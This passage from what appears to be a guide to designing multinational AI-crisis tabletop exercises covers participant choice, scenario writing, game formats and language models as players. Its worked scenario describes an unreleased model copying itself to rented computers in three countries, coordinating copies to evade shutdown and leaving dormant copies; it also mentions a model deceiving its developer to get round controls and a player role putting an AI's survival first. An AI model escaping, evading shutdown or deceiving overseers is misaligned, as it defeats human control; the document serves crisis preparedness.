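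The official's reply works for messages that a delegation wants to deliver. For example, if Americans won't believe an unsupported claim of an accident, they are better off if Chinese intelligence knows that. But the reply doesn't cover what players let slip. Guest and Williams (2024) think such talks are promising, but they warn in *Topics for track IIs* that the talks could spread know-how for building more dangerous systems, and that participants could accidentally reveal what their own side's systems can do. This second risk may be greater in exercises than in ordinary talks, because a player in a hurry shows how an office really works, not just the official account of it.

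Much of the protection for sensitive information comes from choosing the right participants. A general who retired five years ago knows how Pentagon officials think but not what they are planning this month. An engineer from a leading lab is a riskier choice, and a scenario about legal powers and public statements doesn't need one. Organizers also have to weigh what a delegation might reveal against what it learns. The Americans learned that Chinese experts define lethal autonomous weapons differently than they do, which they might otherwise have discovered after an accident.

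### Serving or former officials

When serving officials are the wrong choice, the signs appear early. They read from talking points and keep asking whether the session is off the record. Former officials speak more freely, but they may describe how a ministry worked years ago. If nobody in government has asked to hear what they learned, the exercise probably did little more than bring former colleagues together.

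Many organisers compromise by inviting serving officials in a private capacity, which lets them speak freely but leaves their ministries under no obligation to act on what they say. The Singapore game did this. People familiar with the game said the participants had included serving officials from the region. When reporters asked, Singapore's defence ministry said that none of its own officials had attended, the Pentagon knew of no official American participation, and the ministries of Indonesia and Vietnam didn't reply.

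Sun wants scholars and retired officers to keep communication going and build a consensus among experts that can later support official talks. That role seems right for regular confidence-building. In a sudden crisis, two retired generals who trust each other are useful only if someone in office is willing to use them as go-betweens. Organisers can make that more likely by arranging before the exercise to brief current officials, as the American team did before the Thailand exercise.

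### Ministers or working staff

Ministers can commit a government, but few will give an exercise a whole day. Some organisers use former leaders instead, as Atlantic Storm did in 2005 for a fictional smallpox attack. Others accept whatever time ministers will give. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, planned a 55-minute ministerial session on AI crises for a summit in India in February 2026, followed by two or three private calls to turn the discussion into projects. AI Safety Asia (2026) describes the five speakers it names as "senior experts" and mentions no serving minister. The session was a panel discussion, not an exercise, but it gives a fair idea of how much ministerial attention an organiser can count on.

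Ministers are the wrong choice if their aides answer every practical question, as are working staff if they stop the play at each decision by writing "refer to the minister".

AI Safety Asia also planned a tabletop exercise with Chatham House on a regional AI incident. It was scheduled for 7 July 2026 in Geneva, alongside the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance. There seems to be no public account of the session or its findings, so it is unclear whether it took place.

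Seven weeks later, on 24 August, AI Safety Asia did run one in Dalian, China. The exercise was for the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council, a regional policy network, and took place during a meeting of senior officials from APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Luo and Miailhe (2026) report that about forty people from a dozen economies took part, from governments, business, universities and think tanks. They formed two taskforces and spent three rounds managing an AI-related disruption to shipping and trade. Participants needed no technical expertise, and no AI provider was named in the scenario.

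In every round, each participant privately rated their concern, the economic damage and how well they understood the cause. Concern and estimated damage rose sharply from the second round, while understanding stayed low until late in the exercise. Luo and Miailhe conclude that any arrangement that requires a confirmed cause will start too late. The trouble turned out to come from interactions between AI systems that were each doing what their operators intended, so no single party was at fault. Players also had no accepted way to recognise or classify an AI incident.

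The taskforces worked separately, and both asked for a cooperation channel agreed in advance. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the organisers had built the exercise around whether participants knew whom to call, and both groups faced the same scenario. The private ratings are more persuasive because players gave them before they knew how the scenario ended, although the published account includes no figures.

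The Dalian exercise did get officials' attention, which many exercises fail to do. The organisers held it where officials were already gathered, so the results fed into an APEC policy dialogue the next day, and the council's executive director briefed the senior officials' plenary.

Both taskforces wanted the channel to run from technical staff up to trade policy, and the players can come from the same range of levels. Each government could send the person who would take the first call, that person's director, and an adviser who can get a minister on the phone. Chatham House would add the AI safety and security institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. It wants governments to establish them in advance as technical authorities for a crisis. If a minister has only an hour, the best time is the last hour of the exercise, when the staff have reached a decision they can't make themselves.

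### AI developers at the table

If AI developers don't take part, players answer technical questions with "we would ask the company", and the exercise team has to make up the reply. Companies did take part in the June 2024 exercise in Virginia, which brought more than 50 experts together for four hours. CISA lists OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir among the companies, alongside the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense Department.

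The most practical result was better contacts between the government and the companies. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told Axios that the exercise had helped each side work out the right people to contact on the other when something goes wrong. A second exercise, hosted by Scale AI, included firms that use AI in critical infrastructure. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, this exercise tested a draft of a playbook that the agency was writing. In January 2025 CISA published the finished playbook, which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about an incident and what the agency may do with it. About 150 specialists contributed to it through the two exercises.

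It is less clear what the foreign officials gained. Axios listed "international government offices" among the participants, but CISA's announcement names none of them, and the contacts that Romans described were between American officials and companies. Hearing engineers explain what they would do in the first hours of an emergency might be reason enough for a country with no leading developer to attend. Organisers who want foreign delegations to get more from an exercise should give them a decision to make, such as whether to disconnect a system on the company's word alone.

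Developers also bring their own interests. Several firms at the Virginia exercise sold security products for AI, and CISA's announcement of the exercise included approving statements from ten companies. A company may also hide a weakness from competitors in the room, and officials can hardly discuss seizing its servers in front of its lawyer. One solution is to have companies play the technical rounds and leave before governments decide whether to use legal powers against them.

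When a rival takes part, the type of employee matters as much as the company. In Munich, Michael Sellitto, who handled geopolitics and security policy at Anthropic, chaired the session on ranking AI risks with the Chinese experts. A policy specialist like him can explain whom the company would warn, and when, without needing to know how its engineers build the model.

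## Writing the scenario

Emergency planners usually rank threats by likelihood and harm, then rehearse the highest-ranked ones. AI emergencies are hard to rank because so few have happened and experts' forecasts of AI progress differ by orders of magnitude.

Ranking risks can fail even for a familiar threat. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting preparations didn't allow for people who spread a virus without feeling ill, as many did with COVID-19. Collecting scenarios without any system can be just as misleading. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national planning concerned terrorism, so the list of capabilities drawn from them leaned towards terrorism too. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use both cases to argue for a different method.

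### Picking a scenario without a forecast

The method starts from the capabilities a government would need. Planners build a varied set of scenarios, rate each capability against each scenario, and then decide which capabilities to invest in. An exercise organiser mainly needs the scenarios, though the ratings help in choosing among them.

The scenarios fall into four classes of threat. For each class, the team picked three questions, which it calls axes, each with two possible answers. It then looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the most severe.

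| Class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do few or many hold the capability? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? | Do few or many hold the capability? |
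| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do few or many hold the capability? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Because the team commits to its questions beforehand, nobody can fill the set with eight versions of the crisis that worries them most. But the choice of classes still limits what the set can contain. One crisis on Chatham House's list, in which autonomous weapons cross a red line and force a deadly response, has no obvious place in the table. The set also seems to have gaps. Four classes of eight would make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

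Raters then ask five questions about each capability in each scenario. Three have yes-or-no answers: does the scenario create a need for the capability, could a competent government improvise it in time, and would the response fail without it? The other two use three-point scales to rate how much the capability would help and the costs and harm of using it. One example is the power to cut a runaway model off from rented computers. The need is clear, and probably nothing else would work. But a government without the legal authority could hardly improvise it in time, and using it might interrupt service for other customers of the same data centre.

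So far the method is only a proof of concept. Mengesha and colleagues themselves rated 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice. In this pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, and governments could improvise less of the response than in biological or cyber scenarios. International joint action ranked near the top under most of the decision rules the team tried. These results help the case of anyone who wants to hold multinational exercises on loss of control, but the method needs many more raters before a sponsor relies on them.

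An organiser can use the table with its current ratings. The simplest way is to rule out combinations that one country could handle alone and choose one in which each government needs something from another. For the next exercise, the organiser changes a single answer. In the pilot, the capabilities required differed about as much between scenarios in the same class as between scenarios in different classes, so a small change may teach players as much as a new threat would.

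### A model on rented computers

In one case suggested by Mengesha and colleagues, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers would it need to stop the model? These questions are harder to answer when the computers are in three countries. The version below, in which all names are invented, is a loss-of-control scenario. Only one company has the model, the threatened harm is tangible, and the AI hasn't begun to improve itself.

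> **Monday, 8 a.m.** Tessel, an AI company in Norland, has learned that one of its unreleased models is running on rented computers in Norland, Estmark and Vella. A rental company in Estmark noticed an unusual load and called Tessel. The copies have been running for at least six days. A firm registered in Vella opened the accounts, and its listed director does not seem to exist. Nobody has reported any damage. Tessel does not know whether the model copied itself out or somebody took it.

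> **Inject 1, Monday, 11 a.m.** Tessel tells Norland's government that the copies are complete and asks for 24 hours of silence while it questions its staff.

Norland must decide whether to warn the other two governments before anyone has suffered harm. Real laws might not prompt it to do so. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that under the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models, SB 53, companies mostly don't have to report an incident until it has caused harm. The paper proposes criteria under which a government would raise the alarm internationally as soon as a developer lost control of a model or there was a leak of its weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). The idea comes from the rule that countries must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox. The criteria have been tested only on paper, against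 ten incidents and variations on them.

> **Inject 2, Monday, 5 p.m.** The rental company in Estmark can switch off its machines within ten minutes. Tessel's engineers have seen the copies exchange messages and think the others may move if one is shut down. In Vella, only a judge can order a shutdown, and the judge will hear the case at nine tomorrow.

Estmark must decide whether to act alone or wait sixteen hours for Vella. Norland, whose company built the model, can only make requests. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that governments facing a model that has spread abroad must either coordinate or violate another country's sovereignty.

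> **Inject 3, Tuesday, noon.** All known copies are off. Data centre operators elsewhere could search for hidden ones, but they would need a technical description of the model, and Tessel regards that description as a trade secret.

Norland must decide whether to make Tessel hand over the description. Until the search is finished, none of the three governments can safely announce that the emergency has ended. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a model from eliminating the threat because a hostile system might leave dormant copies that start up again once governments relax.

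Writers can also time injects using Mengesha and colleagues' procedure for judging when a capability becomes relevant. At each point in the story, they ask whether the need has arisen, whether a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and whether the action can reach its target. At eleven on Monday, a warning from Norland passes all three tests. A joint shutdown fails the second because Vella's government hasn't heard about the copies, so an inject demanding a shutdown would only confuse participants.

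### If somebody stole it

If a person copied the model, the computers, accounts and dates would stay the same, and only the answer about intent would change. But since intent isn't a criterion for the loss-of-control class, the scenario would move to the cyberattack class.

| Decision | The model escaped | Somebody stole it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom should Norland warn? | Both governments, since all three have the same problem | Estmark, but perhaps not Vella, whose government may be behind the false firm |
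| When should the machines go off? | As soon as all three countries can act together | Possibly later, because police may want to see who connects to them |
| When is it over? | When a thorough search finds no more copies | Perhaps never, because the thief can keep a copy on a disk in a drawer |
| What does Norland demand? | Help with the search | Arrests, and an explanation if the thief worked for a state |

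The case for an early alarm is the same for a theft as for an escape, because Gomez and colleagues treat leaked weights and a loss of developer control alike. The law might treat them differently. Gomez and colleagues read SB 53 as requiring a developer to report a model that deceived it to get round its controls, even if no harm followed, but to report leaked weights only once they have led to death, injury or property damage. Under a law like that, on Monday morning Tessel might have to report an escape but not a theft.

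Organisers can also leave the question open until Monday evening and have each delegation write down which steps it would take without knowing the answer. Warning Estmark makes sense either way, but the decision to warn Vella is difficult. Delegations that have argued about it will know roughly what to expect from each other the next time a false company is found in a country's territory.

### Realism and uncertainty

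Technical details need to be right where a decision depends on them. For example, players will ask whether Tessel could really have gone six days without noticing that its own model had got out. It could, since OpenAI apparently didn't know for about a week that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). But players don't need to know which software flaw let Tessel's model out, and including it would give the engineers something to argue about while the diplomats waited.

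Real incidents also contain details that few writers would invent. Fortune (2026) reported that during the July attack, the safety restrictions on one lab's model hindered Hugging Face's defenders, so the company used an open-source model from the Chinese firm Z.ai instead. A similar inject could make Estmark choose between a slow defence and a tool from a rival country. Developers could supply more material. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes that AI companies give governments the accounts of possible failures they write during hazard analysis, partly for use in tabletop exercises.

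The scenario's writers also need to decide how severe the harm is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish three degrees of loss of control: "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. Bounded loss of control usually suits a multinational exercise best, because a mild case doesn't require several governments to respond and extinction would leave them with no decisions to make. Stix and colleagues also found no agreed definition of loss of control among experts, so the players' briefing should define the term for the game.

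Assumptions about what AI can do go out of date fastest. CNAS says that in early 2026, the models companies used internally were about two months ahead of the public ones. A writer who describes an unreleased model from public evidence, for an exercise six months away, could be eight months behind by the time the exercise runs. It helps to list every assumption about the model's abilities on one page, separate from the story, and have an engineer correct that page in the last week. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on which developments should trigger a rewrite. They cite the US planning scenarios of the mid-2000s, which kept shaping the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

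A scenario that leaves responsibility uncertain takes more preparation than it seems to. The exercise team should write down what really happened, even if players never find out, so that its members don't give contradictory answers to the same question. Each delegation can hold a different piece of evidence. Norland might have Tessel's staff records, Estmark the payment records for the computers, and Vella the registration papers of the false firm. No delegation can solve the case alone, so players see what they gain by sharing. Every inject needs a deadline, or cautious officials will spend the whole session asking for more facts.

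### The Canadian exercise

In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, brought about 30 people to Ottawa for a day. The participants included intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. They discussed possible states of the world in 2030 rather than an incident that unfolds by the hour.

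*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, explains how the organisers built these worlds. They combined five speeds of AI progress, from a stall to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), with two answers on whether people can control the AI and three on how many developers lead. From the 30 possible combinations, they picked five by judgement, favouring extreme cases because these are harder and people neglect them. They left out AI at roughly human level because they expected it to turn into superintelligence almost at once. They included superintelligence under human control, though they thought it highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are hoping for it.

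As a result, three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence. The written reasons make this bias easy to see, but a set like this could still skew a government's plans, much as the terrorism scenarios did in the United States.

The method suits a sponsor who wants to explore the issues. The discussions ranged from job losses to a nuclear first strike, and several participants said it was the first time such a mixed group had met on the subject. But nobody had to make a decision under time pressure, so the event couldn't show whether one office would have called another. The scenarios also became outdated, even though they were set years ahead. One has AI agents in 2030 completing coding and engineering tasks that would take an expert several hours or days, but the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had already exceeded that level.

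### Country names and secrets

The Ottawa workshop also shows how naming a country can affect a discussion. Two of its scenarios had a single superintelligence, under American control in one and Chinese control in the other. Participants debated the benefits of the American version as well as its dangers, which included nuclear war. They named no benefits of the Chinese version, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". This wasn't a controlled comparison, since different people may have discussed each version, and Canadians had some reason to fear an ally less than a rival. Even so, if a Chinese delegation had been present, the Chinese version would probably have led to a quarrel about China.

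Fictional names like Norland avoid some of that, as Green-Land and Blue-Land did for the American and Chinese experts. They also remove things that matter in a crisis, such as real laws, treaties and duty officers. As a compromise, each delegation can apply its own country's law under the invented name, so a French team playing Estmark has French powers to close a data centre. Real names are better among allies who mainly want to find out whom to call. The model and its developer can be fictional in either case. RAND invented a model called FlowGPT for its exercises with European officials.

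Writers can usually do without classified facts. Mengesha and colleagues drew all their scenarios from published sources, and argue that allies can exchange such a set easily because it describes threats and contains no intelligence. Commercial secrets are harder to leave out because a decision may depend on one. In the third inject, nobody can search for hidden copies without Tessel's description of its model. The writer can invent both the secret and the harm from sharing it. For example, Norland could learn from a card that a competitor could use the description to copy Tessel's next product. The players then face a real trade-off, and no actual company has to reveal anything.

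Organizers also have to decide who may read the scenario before play. CISA didn't disclose what incident its players simulated in June 2024, and Axios described such secrecy as standard practice for tabletop exercises. But governments are unlikely to send officials to an exercise whose scenario nobody on their side has checked. Each government could name one person to read and correct the scenario beforehand, on condition that this person doesn't play.

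### Signs of a bad scenario

A trial run with a few colleagues who haven't read the scenario takes an afternoon and catches many faults. If they all write down the same answer to an inject within a minute, the answer is obvious and there's little point in flying people in to discuss it. For example, whether Norland should warn its neighbours is a hard question while nobody has been hurt, but it would be easy if the copies had already attacked a power station.

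A scenario also has a problem if no participant is willing to play the villain. Officials asked to represent a government that stole a model may refuse or play it as a caricature, because a colleague at home could read the after-action report and take the role-play seriously. The exercise team can play that government instead. Vella could also be innocent but look guilty, which gives its players a position they can defend with some energy.

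An ending fixed in advance is worse, because it makes every decision pointless. In the last of the Ottawa scenarios, nobody could control a superintelligence, it was most likely too late to stop it once it existed, and it destroyed humanity. That may be a fair warning, and it led participants to discuss prevention, but a crisis team would have had nothing to do. To check for this fault, the writer can ask what happens if the players do well. If Estmark and Vella switch off their machines together, the later search should turn up fewer hidden copies than if Estmark had acted alone, so the third inject needs two versions.

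Other faults appear only during play. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) warns that an exercise can stall when trainees miss a step the designer thought obvious. For example, Norland's team might never ask Tessel which other countries the copies are in. The paper suggests releasing injects in response to players' answers instead of at fixed times, so the exercise team could have Tessel call back with the list. *Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training* (2026) also favours adjusting injects to what players do, and cautions against maximising their number or intensity. In a half-day exercise, three injects leave roughly an hour for each decision.

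## Choosing the format and the rules of play

The rules determine what players can do with a scenario. Suppose Norland, Estmark and Vella want to promise one another that nobody will restart Tessel's model for a month. In a guided discussion, they announce the promise and the facilitator moves on to the next inject. In a free role-play, an umpire decides whether everyone keeps it. In a board game with written rules, the promise may have no effect unless the designer anticipated it.

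| Format | Realism | Repeatability | Freedom to invent an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided discussion | High for laws and procedures, low for consequences | Good, because every group gets the same injects | Complete, but nobody tests the agreement |
| Free role-play with an umpire | Depends on what the umpire knows | Poor, because another umpire might rule differently | Complete, and the umpire can test the agreement |
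| Board game with written rules | Good only where the designer understood the real world | The best of these formats | Limited to what the rules reward or punish |

RAND used guided discussion for its three European sessions. In the second turn, a competitor to FlowGPT appeared with the same abilities, few safety constraints and open weights, so governments lost the leverage they had in the first turn. Every group faced the same change, so RAND could compare their answers. The same six issues dominated all three sessions. The drawback is that better decisions earlier apparently could not have prevented the change. The Day After exercises on AGI, covered in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, also rely mainly on discussion.

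Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, has used both of the other formats. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Cambridge research centre that helped design the game, explains that players could at first take any action they liked, openly or in secret, and an expert facilitator told them what happened next. The designers later wrote rules for each role's powers, for research and for resolving actions. According to CSER, the rules made play more consistent, let a wider range of people take part fully, and reduced the expertise facilitators needed.

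An umpire's rulings are more sensitive when several countries play. If a British umpire rules that the French police fail to get into a data centre, the French delegation may take this as a British opinion of the French police. Some wargames use neutral adjudicators who are separate from the facilitator, partly to avoid such suspicion. A multinational exercise could appoint one adjudicator from each country and have them agree on each ruling.

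For most exercises on an AI emergency, a mixture of written rules and umpires' judgement seems best. The rules can fix the timetable and who may send messages to whom, while the umpires decide the results of the players' actions. Organisers who hope for an agreement should leave out points and winners, because otherwise delegations will play for points.

### How Intelligence Rising works

The game shows in some detail the good and bad effects written rules can have. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues give the main account in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025; preprint 2024). They call the game a tabletop exercise, but in the terms used here it is a wargame.

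Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything its players think of, and assigns its AI researchers to projects. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done, and the facilitator then works out all the results at once. Teams can keep some choices secret, although *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a briefing for players, requires at least one public action per turn.

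Every team has four resources: soft power, hard power, cyber power and a budget. Soft power covers influence over opinion and laws, and hard power is military. To resolve an action, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and each five or six counts as a success. If an action needs only one success, the chance of success with *n* dice is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 56 per cent with two dice and 80 per cent with four.

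Research follows a "technology tree", in which teams must develop basic technologies before they can build on them. One branch covers language models and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Teams earn rewards for products along the way, such as a point of soft power for developing automated propaganda. The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe.

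Some crises come from the research, when new products create "concerns" such as disinformation or unemployment. Players can use their actions to reduce these concerns. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and falls if they don't, or if the United States and China attack each other. By the fourth turn it may be down to 2 or 3. The facilitator can also introduce shocks, and every second turn a dice roll decides an American presidential election.

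A team wins by safely building transformative AI, or by getting one of its resources three points ahead of the next highest and keeping it there for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or somebody builds transformative AI without sufficient safety measures.

### Forty-three games

Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Most games had 8 to 12 players. The published client list includes universities, AI companies, think tanks and two insurance companies, but no governments. Players were mostly young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, and many worked in AI or were training to.

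The companies nearly always raced each other when research was public. They told governments how important safety was, then often neglected it themselves. Cyber espionage was common, and in quite a few games the side that was behind launched an attack to stop the leader. The players representing China and its company often sat and planned together, although nobody had told them to. No team delayed transformative AI because of safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

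Players agreed to slow AI development or to pursue it jointly in only a few games. The United States and China often negotiated near the end, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that under time pressure they usually failed to find terms that suited both. When they drafted an agreement in a hurry, someone often broke it, and cyberattacks or fighting followed in the closing minutes.

Facilitators could test a treaty with a "defection check", in which they privately asked each party whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was harder if the players had put effort into verification. Usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity cheated.

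The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and then signed a treaty with strict verification. It also helped if the treaty guaranteed the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Without that guarantee, the side that was behind could see its rival's success as a threat to its existence and attack. When a Republican replaced a Democrat as American president, this usually damaged trust and existing agreements. Even if nobody broke the treaty, the facilitator typically still rolled dice to decide the ending.

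In the games, agreements made in haste failed, and those with years of preparation did better. If the same were true in real life, that would be a strong argument for regular confidence-building. But the evidence is the recollection of three facilitators, who all helped design the game and write the paper. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. A colleague who hadn't run any games collected their memories through a structured exercise, which is better than an informal chat, but the facilitators had been swapping lessons for years. The paper doesn't report how many treaties players signed, kept or broke.

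The rules may also have produced some of the patterns. Deception is hardly surprising when a team can act in secret and win by becoming much stronger than the others. In the defection check, players say whether they would like to cheat at a moment when cheating might win them the game. China seemed more consistent than the United States, perhaps because only the United States had elections. The designers also set AI progress to run faster than they expected, and arranged for companies to outpace any government that didn't plan ahead, so the players' finding that governments were too slow partly reflects the design.

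Changing one rule at a time would help facilitators distinguish the effects of the rules from those of the players' behaviour. For instance, they could run ten games in which all actions are public, or in which no one can win through superior power, and count how many treaties last. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Players may also portray their roles inaccurately. They were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues aren't sure that the confident players were accurate. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, so there is little reason to trust their understanding of China's political system.

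### The AI 2027 exercise

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts of AI, runs a looser game based on its scenario *AI 2027*. According to its *About Us* page, it has run the exercise more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 people playing for four hours. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as journalists and congressional staffers. Of the players on public record, those staffers come closest to being government officials. There seems to be no published account of a game among officials from several countries.

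The original version of the AI 2027 tabletop exercise starts in April 2027, when an American company has built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. A later version starts in January 2028. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an invitation to one session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, sets out the rules. Players represent the US government, China, the leadership and safety team of a leading company, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. Each player does what their role would realistically do. The facilitator, known as "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice only when the outcome is uncertain.

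These published rules include no scores or conditions for winning. A turn takes about half an hour, as in Intelligence Rising, but it covers one to three months of simulated time instead of two years. The shorter period leaves more room for negotiation between events, but it is still far too long for an emergency in which governments must respond by the next morning. Organisers could keep the rules and have each turn cover six hours.

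Having a person play the AI is also worth copying for a loss-of-control scenario. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an afternoon the AI researcher Steven Adler spent in that role. Dice determined his character's values, and he had to put his own survival before what was right for humanity. Adler admits that a real superintelligence would have made better plans than he did. A clever engineer might play a model like Tessel's well enough, since it is dangerous but not superhuman. The player could decide whether the model's copies move when Estmark shuts its machines down, so that the other teams face an AI that reacts to them.

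Most runs of the AI 2027 exercise end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks occur in every run, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs include a world war. Intelligence Rising produced similar stories under different rules, so its scoring is a little less likely to have been the only cause. But both games begin with an AI race between the United States and China, and both have drawn many players from the small community that worries about advanced AI.

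The evidence from the AI Futures Project's exercise is also partly circular. The group used experience from more than a dozen exercises to write *AI 2027*, and its exercise then begins inside that scenario. Exercises also informed its *AI 2040*, a more hopeful scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. A minister who reads *AI 2027* and then plays the game therefore hasn't seen two independent pieces of evidence.

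### AI models as players

Rival officials are hard to invite and experts who can imitate them are scarce, so some organisers have used a language model to play them. A model can play the same crisis dozens of times, and using one avoids the risk that an official will embarrass their superiors.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a side's action with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew about the accident.

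No model ever gave in or withdrew, even under acute pressure; at most, they reduced the violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. Deadlines greatly affected who won. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won 75 per cent of those with a deadline. Claude won all its open-ended games against the other models but only 33 per cent of those with a deadline.

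There were no human players in these games, so the results can't show whether people would have yielded. Every game also produced a winner, which gives a player little reason to compromise. Payne considers such simulations useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning, but he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models handling a crisis between the United States and China were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Newer models may well behave differently, which would make it harder to compare this year's exercise with last year's.

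Payne's rules could be more useful to organisers than his results. Human delegations can also write down a public statement and a private action separately. The accident rule would suit the Green-Land problem. One delegation would get a card saying that its system malfunctioned, and would have to persuade another delegation, which saw only the damage, that this was true. The effect of deadlines is a reason to be careful about announcing the last turn, since human players might also become reckless if they know which turn is last.

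*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on a game run by George Mason University's National Security Institute in November 2025, in which 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia played by what the report calls "ChatGPT 4.0". In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard, under naval escort. In each of five turns, the NATO players had 30 minutes to reach a majority decision. If they failed, the alliance did nothing, although individual countries could still act. The model's instructions covered Russia's priorities and institutions and included a penalty for risky escalation. It had to produce one national decision per turn.

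The model playing Russia was a capable opponent in some respects. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The NATO players then split between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument. An exercise on alliance decisions needs that kind of disagreement, and a polite colleague in the same role might not have caused it.

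But the attachés and four outside experts on Russia found the model too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion. It kept up steady pressure that sometimes seemed to have little to do with what NATO did, and players couldn't tell what it was trying to achieve. It also made factual mistakes, even though a supervisor was checking its moves for obvious errors. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime safety convention that doesn't provide for one, as the Latvian attaché pointed out during play, and it offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas that Russia doesn't sell there. Since no Russian took part or reviewed the game, even the favourable judgements only show that the model matched what Western experts expect of Russia.

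Officials therefore leave such a game with expectations about the model's prompt and training data. Russian officials learn nothing about NATO officials, so the expectations aren't mutual. Wolfe also notes that the model never tried the direct contact between leaders that has marked Russian behaviour in past crises. That omission is serious in an exercise meant to create working contacts, and better instructions wouldn't really fix it. Even if the model sent a convincing private message from a deputy minister, participants would have no real deputy minister to call the following year.

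Models are better suited to preparation. A team can use one to find holes in a scenario before the delegations arrive, or to practise against an opponent that responds quickly. Teams can also compare human decisions with a model's. In the National Security Institute's *AI vs. Human Decision-Making*, a human security cabinet and a cabinet of AI systems handled the same Taiwan Strait crisis separately, and the participants then compared the outcomes. Two rival governments could each do this at home before meeting, as long as nobody treats the AI cabinet's decisions as a forecast of what the other government will do.

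### What fits into four hours

Many organisers want an exercise that fits into a morning. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* reports that Intelligence Rising takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated form. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its designers, said that the team had tried hard to shorten it but "it just doesn't work". Wargames lasting several days can take a year or more to plan.

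Talking takes more time than organisers expect. The time needed for formal statements is the number of teams multiplied by the number of turns and the length of each statement. Four teams making five-minute statements in each of three turns need 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 minutes. Consecutive interpretation, in which the interpreter speaks after the speaker pauses, roughly doubles this to 120 minutes. Twelve delegations would need three hours, or about six with interpretation, not including time for replies.

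The table applies this to a four-hour event with four teams. Consecutive interpretation also doubles the length of the briefing and debriefing. The shorter plan has two turns and two-minute statements. The figures are in minutes and, apart from the arithmetic, are only reasonable guesses.

| | One language | Interpreted, same plan | Interpreted, shorter plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 20 | 40 | 40 |
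| Statements | 60 | 120 | 32 |
| Break | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Debriefing | 45 | 90 | 90 |
| Left for decisions and negotiation | 100 | −25 | 63 |

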